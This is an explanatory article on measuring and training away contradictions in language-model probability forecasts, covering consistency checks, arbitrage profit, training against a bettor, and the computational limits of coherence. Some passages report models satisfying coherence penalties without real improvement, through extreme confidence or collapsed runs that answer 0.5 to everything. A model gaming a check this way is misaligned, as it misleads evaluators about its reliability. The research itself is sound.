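| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than either, and at least P plus Q minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most P plus Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
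| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q", weighted by the chances of Q and not Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that knows nothing and always answers 0.5 still obeys seven of the ten rules. It breaks only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules, which had the three highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

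The correlations may also reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a standard knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. The conditional check had much higher correlations, but Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck.

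Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

### A forecaster that bets against itself

The calculation that scores a contradiction also gives the coherent prices the trader would move the market to. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to build a forecaster that corrects itself. Given a question, it writes a related one, forecasts both with GPT-4o-mini, and reports the corrected probability for the original question.

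This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the correction, especially negation, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. This may be partly because the guarantee covers the total error over all the related questions, while an accuracy test counts only the error on the original question. If the model forecasts its own rewritten questions badly, adjusting its forecast for the original question towards those forecasts can make it less accurate.

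The method doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check it uses to correct forecasts. Suppose the forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. It corrects the first forecast to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third. These corrected forecasts are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the correction on the corrected forecasts helps, but each extra level of a two-question check doubles the number of forecasts, so four levels take 16.

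### Checks on later models

The models in this study date from 2024, but the newer ones that Andrews and Sarkar tested also contradicted themselves. The more coherent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. Training data for some of the models may have included the outcomes, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

Because these checks don't need outcomes, they can cover events many years away. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average arbitrage profit available from its answers was 0.007 to 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. Without such checks, a firm that trades long-dated contracts would have to wait years for evidence that its model was unreliable.

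Asking about all the related events together removed nearly all the incoherence, but smaller groups had mixed effects. Answers became more coherent when one query asked about an event and its opposite, and less coherent when it paired events with a looser logical connection, so a designer can't simply combine whatever questions arrive together.

A model can also pass some checks by being extremely confident about everything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model how likely its own answers were to be correct. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the model rarely broke the rule for chains of questions, since 1 × 1 = 1. But when it gave several different answers to one question, the sum of their probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

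The researchers also estimated confidence by having the model answer each question 16 times and counting how often its answers agreed. They used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a certain scientist was born. Once someone is told the country, they have only the easier second step left, so their confidence should not fall. The model's confidence fell in 31% of cases. With only 16 answers per question, some of the small falls may be due to chance, but many of the falls were substantial.

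### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why a model's probabilities may change when a question is rephrased. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always says a drug works, and half from one who always says it doesn't. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "the drug works" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one.

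A rival can word the claim formally and sell the model a contract on it at 0.80, then word it informally and buy the same contract back at 0.20. The payouts cancel, so the rival keeps 0.60 whether or not the drug works.

The model has learned the text correctly, because style is evidence about which author is writing. But the style of a customer's question provides no evidence about the drug. More text or a larger model would only make the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 more precise, since ordinary training never compares the answers to two phrasings. The example doesn't show how many of a real model's contradictions arise this way.

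*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* claims more broadly that any program that predicts the next word must give incoherent probabilities. Even if that is right, a rival can profit only from contradictions larger than the cost of trading.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's remedy is to add a bettor to the training. At each step, the bettor finds the bets against the model's answers that guarantee the most profit, and the model's penalty rises with that profit. The bettor looks for contradictions between a claim and its negation, and between two phrasings of the same claim, one a yes-or-no question in Russian and the other a true-or-false question in English.

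Dragonevskiy first measured how much betting profit there was to remove. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and all of them fell below that threshold. The remaining contradictions were concentrated in certain topics. Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where its knowledge was weaker, a bettor could typically guarantee a profit of 0.43 to 0.48 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy accepted the outcome of the original experiment and designed a new one around these weak points.

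In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version four times on facts alone and four times on facts plus the bettor's penalty. On claims and their negations, the median profit was 0.331 after training on facts alone and 0.003 after training with the penalty. But two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, and the model's accuracy on questions requiring a chain of reasoning fell to chance. He found that a collapsed model either answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

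Both collapsed models avoid the penalty because it depends only on whether the answers agree. In a market, either would lose money to anyone who knew the facts. The second experiment therefore added a calibration term, which penalises the squared error on claims whose truth is known. The experiment used ten runs of the main version. The table shows the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, and includes a later test of the calibration term without the bettor.

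| Training | Claim and its negation (median) | Two phrasings (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term alone removed more than half of the contradictions between claims and their negations, because it teaches the model the right answer to both. It did not reduce contradictions between phrasings, so that improvement came from the bettor. The model's accuracy on facts was 84.8% with the full method and 83.2% with facts alone.

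Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability. The calibration term may not be the only cause, because this experiment also used a weaker penalty in its main version and kept the best version of the model from each run. However, four more runs with the calibration term and the original penalty also kept their accuracy.

Unlike the self-correcting forecaster, the trained model became more coherent on a check it hadn't been trained on. This check requires that an agent that is sure A is taller than B and B is taller than C also be sure that A is taller than C. The bettor's average profit on such triples fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. It worked on a new wording of negation too, though less completely than on the wording used in training.

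A bettor can know every logical relation only when a designer has written the questions. In another experiment, a small network had to find the contradictions itself. It received, without labels, four genuine pairs and four false ones, such as a claim and the negation of an unrelated claim. It learned to place about 75% of its bets on genuine pairs, up from about half, and reduced contradictions about as much as the original bettor did.

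The 7-billion-parameter model was harder to train. With the settings from the smaller model, one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs with adjusted settings were stable, but these are too few to show how reliable the method is at this size.

### Coherence from extreme confidence

The 7-billion-parameter model looked very coherent before any training, with a median profit of just 0.0001. Dragonevskiy later found that at least nine in ten of its answers were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. A model that answers 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation passes the consistency check even if the claim is false. So part of the larger model's apparent advantage over the 1.5-billion-parameter model came from confidence rather than better-connected beliefs.

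SmolLM3, a model from another developer, was far more confident about real things than about invented ones, as an honest forecaster should be. A designer should therefore check how extreme the answers are as well as measuring contradictions.

Dragonevskiy wrote this preprint alone, and no outside expert has reviewed it. He set his criteria before each experiment but recorded them only in his own files. All the trained models are small, the questions come from templates, and nobody traded against the models in a market.

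### Other ways to repair contradictions

Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, also train a model by penalising the profit from Dutch books, using four types of logical relation. They report that this improved coherence more than training on the squared error of the model's forecasts did, including on kinds of question outside the training data. This result concerns coherence, and a model can gain coherence while losing accuracy, as the collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment show.

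Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their arbitrage profit as a training signal, because a computer can calculate it exactly for a whole set of answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) extends the idea from stated probabilities to choices. An agent may state coherent probabilities and then trade as if it believed something else.

For example, suppose a cautious agent spends a budget on contracts for approval and refusal, and money is worth the same to it in either case. When approval costs 0.60 and refusal 0.40, it buys more approval contracts, which makes sense only if it gives approval a probability of at least 0.6. When approval costs 0.30 and refusal 0.70, it buys more refusal contracts, which makes sense only if it gives approval a probability of at most 0.3, so no single belief explains both purchases. Andrews proposes a penalty for such patterns, based on a 2015 theorem by Federico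 Echenique and Kota Saito, but he hasn't trained a model with it and knows of no test of this kind on language models. He also stresses that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

Andrews describes two other approaches. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) correct a model's outputs after it produces them, addressing both Dutch books and money pumps, which are series of trades that drain money from an agent with circular preferences. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to forecast real events accurately, and it also did better on the checks by Paleka and colleagues. Training for accuracy may therefore remove some contradictions, but removing them doesn't reliably make a model accurate.

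### Why full coherence is out of reach

All these methods check only a limited number of relations. A linear program can include all 1,024 possible combinations of approvals and refusals for 10 drugs, but 300 drugs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, which is too many to include.

A cleverer method might avoid listing them, but probably not in every case. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 to each of many statements such as "the regulator will do at least one of three things: approve A, refuse B or approve C", each with a different combination of drugs and decisions. Its probabilities are coherent only if all the statements can be true at once. Deciding whether they can is a famous hard problem in computer science, and checking coherence in general is at least as hard. Dragonevskiy cites proofs from 1988 and 1991 that checking coherence is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly verify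 a suitable proof that a set of probabilities is coherent, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a proof quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Checking small groups of claims is much easier than checking all of them together. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group needs only a small calculation. Dragonevskiy shows that even with this limited set of checks, moving to the nearest probabilities that satisfy them lowers the total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true.

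But small checks can miss contradictions. Suppose an agent gives each of three drugs a 0.5 probability of approval, and for each pair of drugs, a 0.8 probability that the regulator will approve exactly one of the two. The probabilities for any one pair are coherent, but a rival can sell the agent all three "exactly one" contracts for 2.40. Because there are only two possible rulings, at least two of the drugs must get the same one. At most two of the contracts can therefore pay, so the rival pays out no more than 2 and keeps at least 0.40.

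### A weaker standard

A rival, like the designer, has limited computing power, so it can't profit from a contradiction that takes too much computation to find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) applies this idea to an agent that prices logical and mathematical claims. The agent updates its prices each day while a separate program gradually proves some of the claims true or false.

A trader exploits this agent if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the agent. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

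Suppose a new arithmetical claim appears every day, and the agent always prices it at 0.50. The program takes weeks to settle each claim, but a quick test shows at once which ones are true. A trader who runs the test gains 0.50 on every contract and can limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to pay before making more. Its gains would grow without limit, so an agent that meets the criterion must eventually stop pricing these claims at 0.50. If no quick test exists, the agent may keep pricing them at 0.50.

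Garrabrant and co-authors also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. This search is far too slow for practical use.

The criterion also sets no deadline for the agent's prices to improve. It rules out unlimited gains over an endless series of days, but a trader may first win any finite amount, so a real agent could run out of money long before then.
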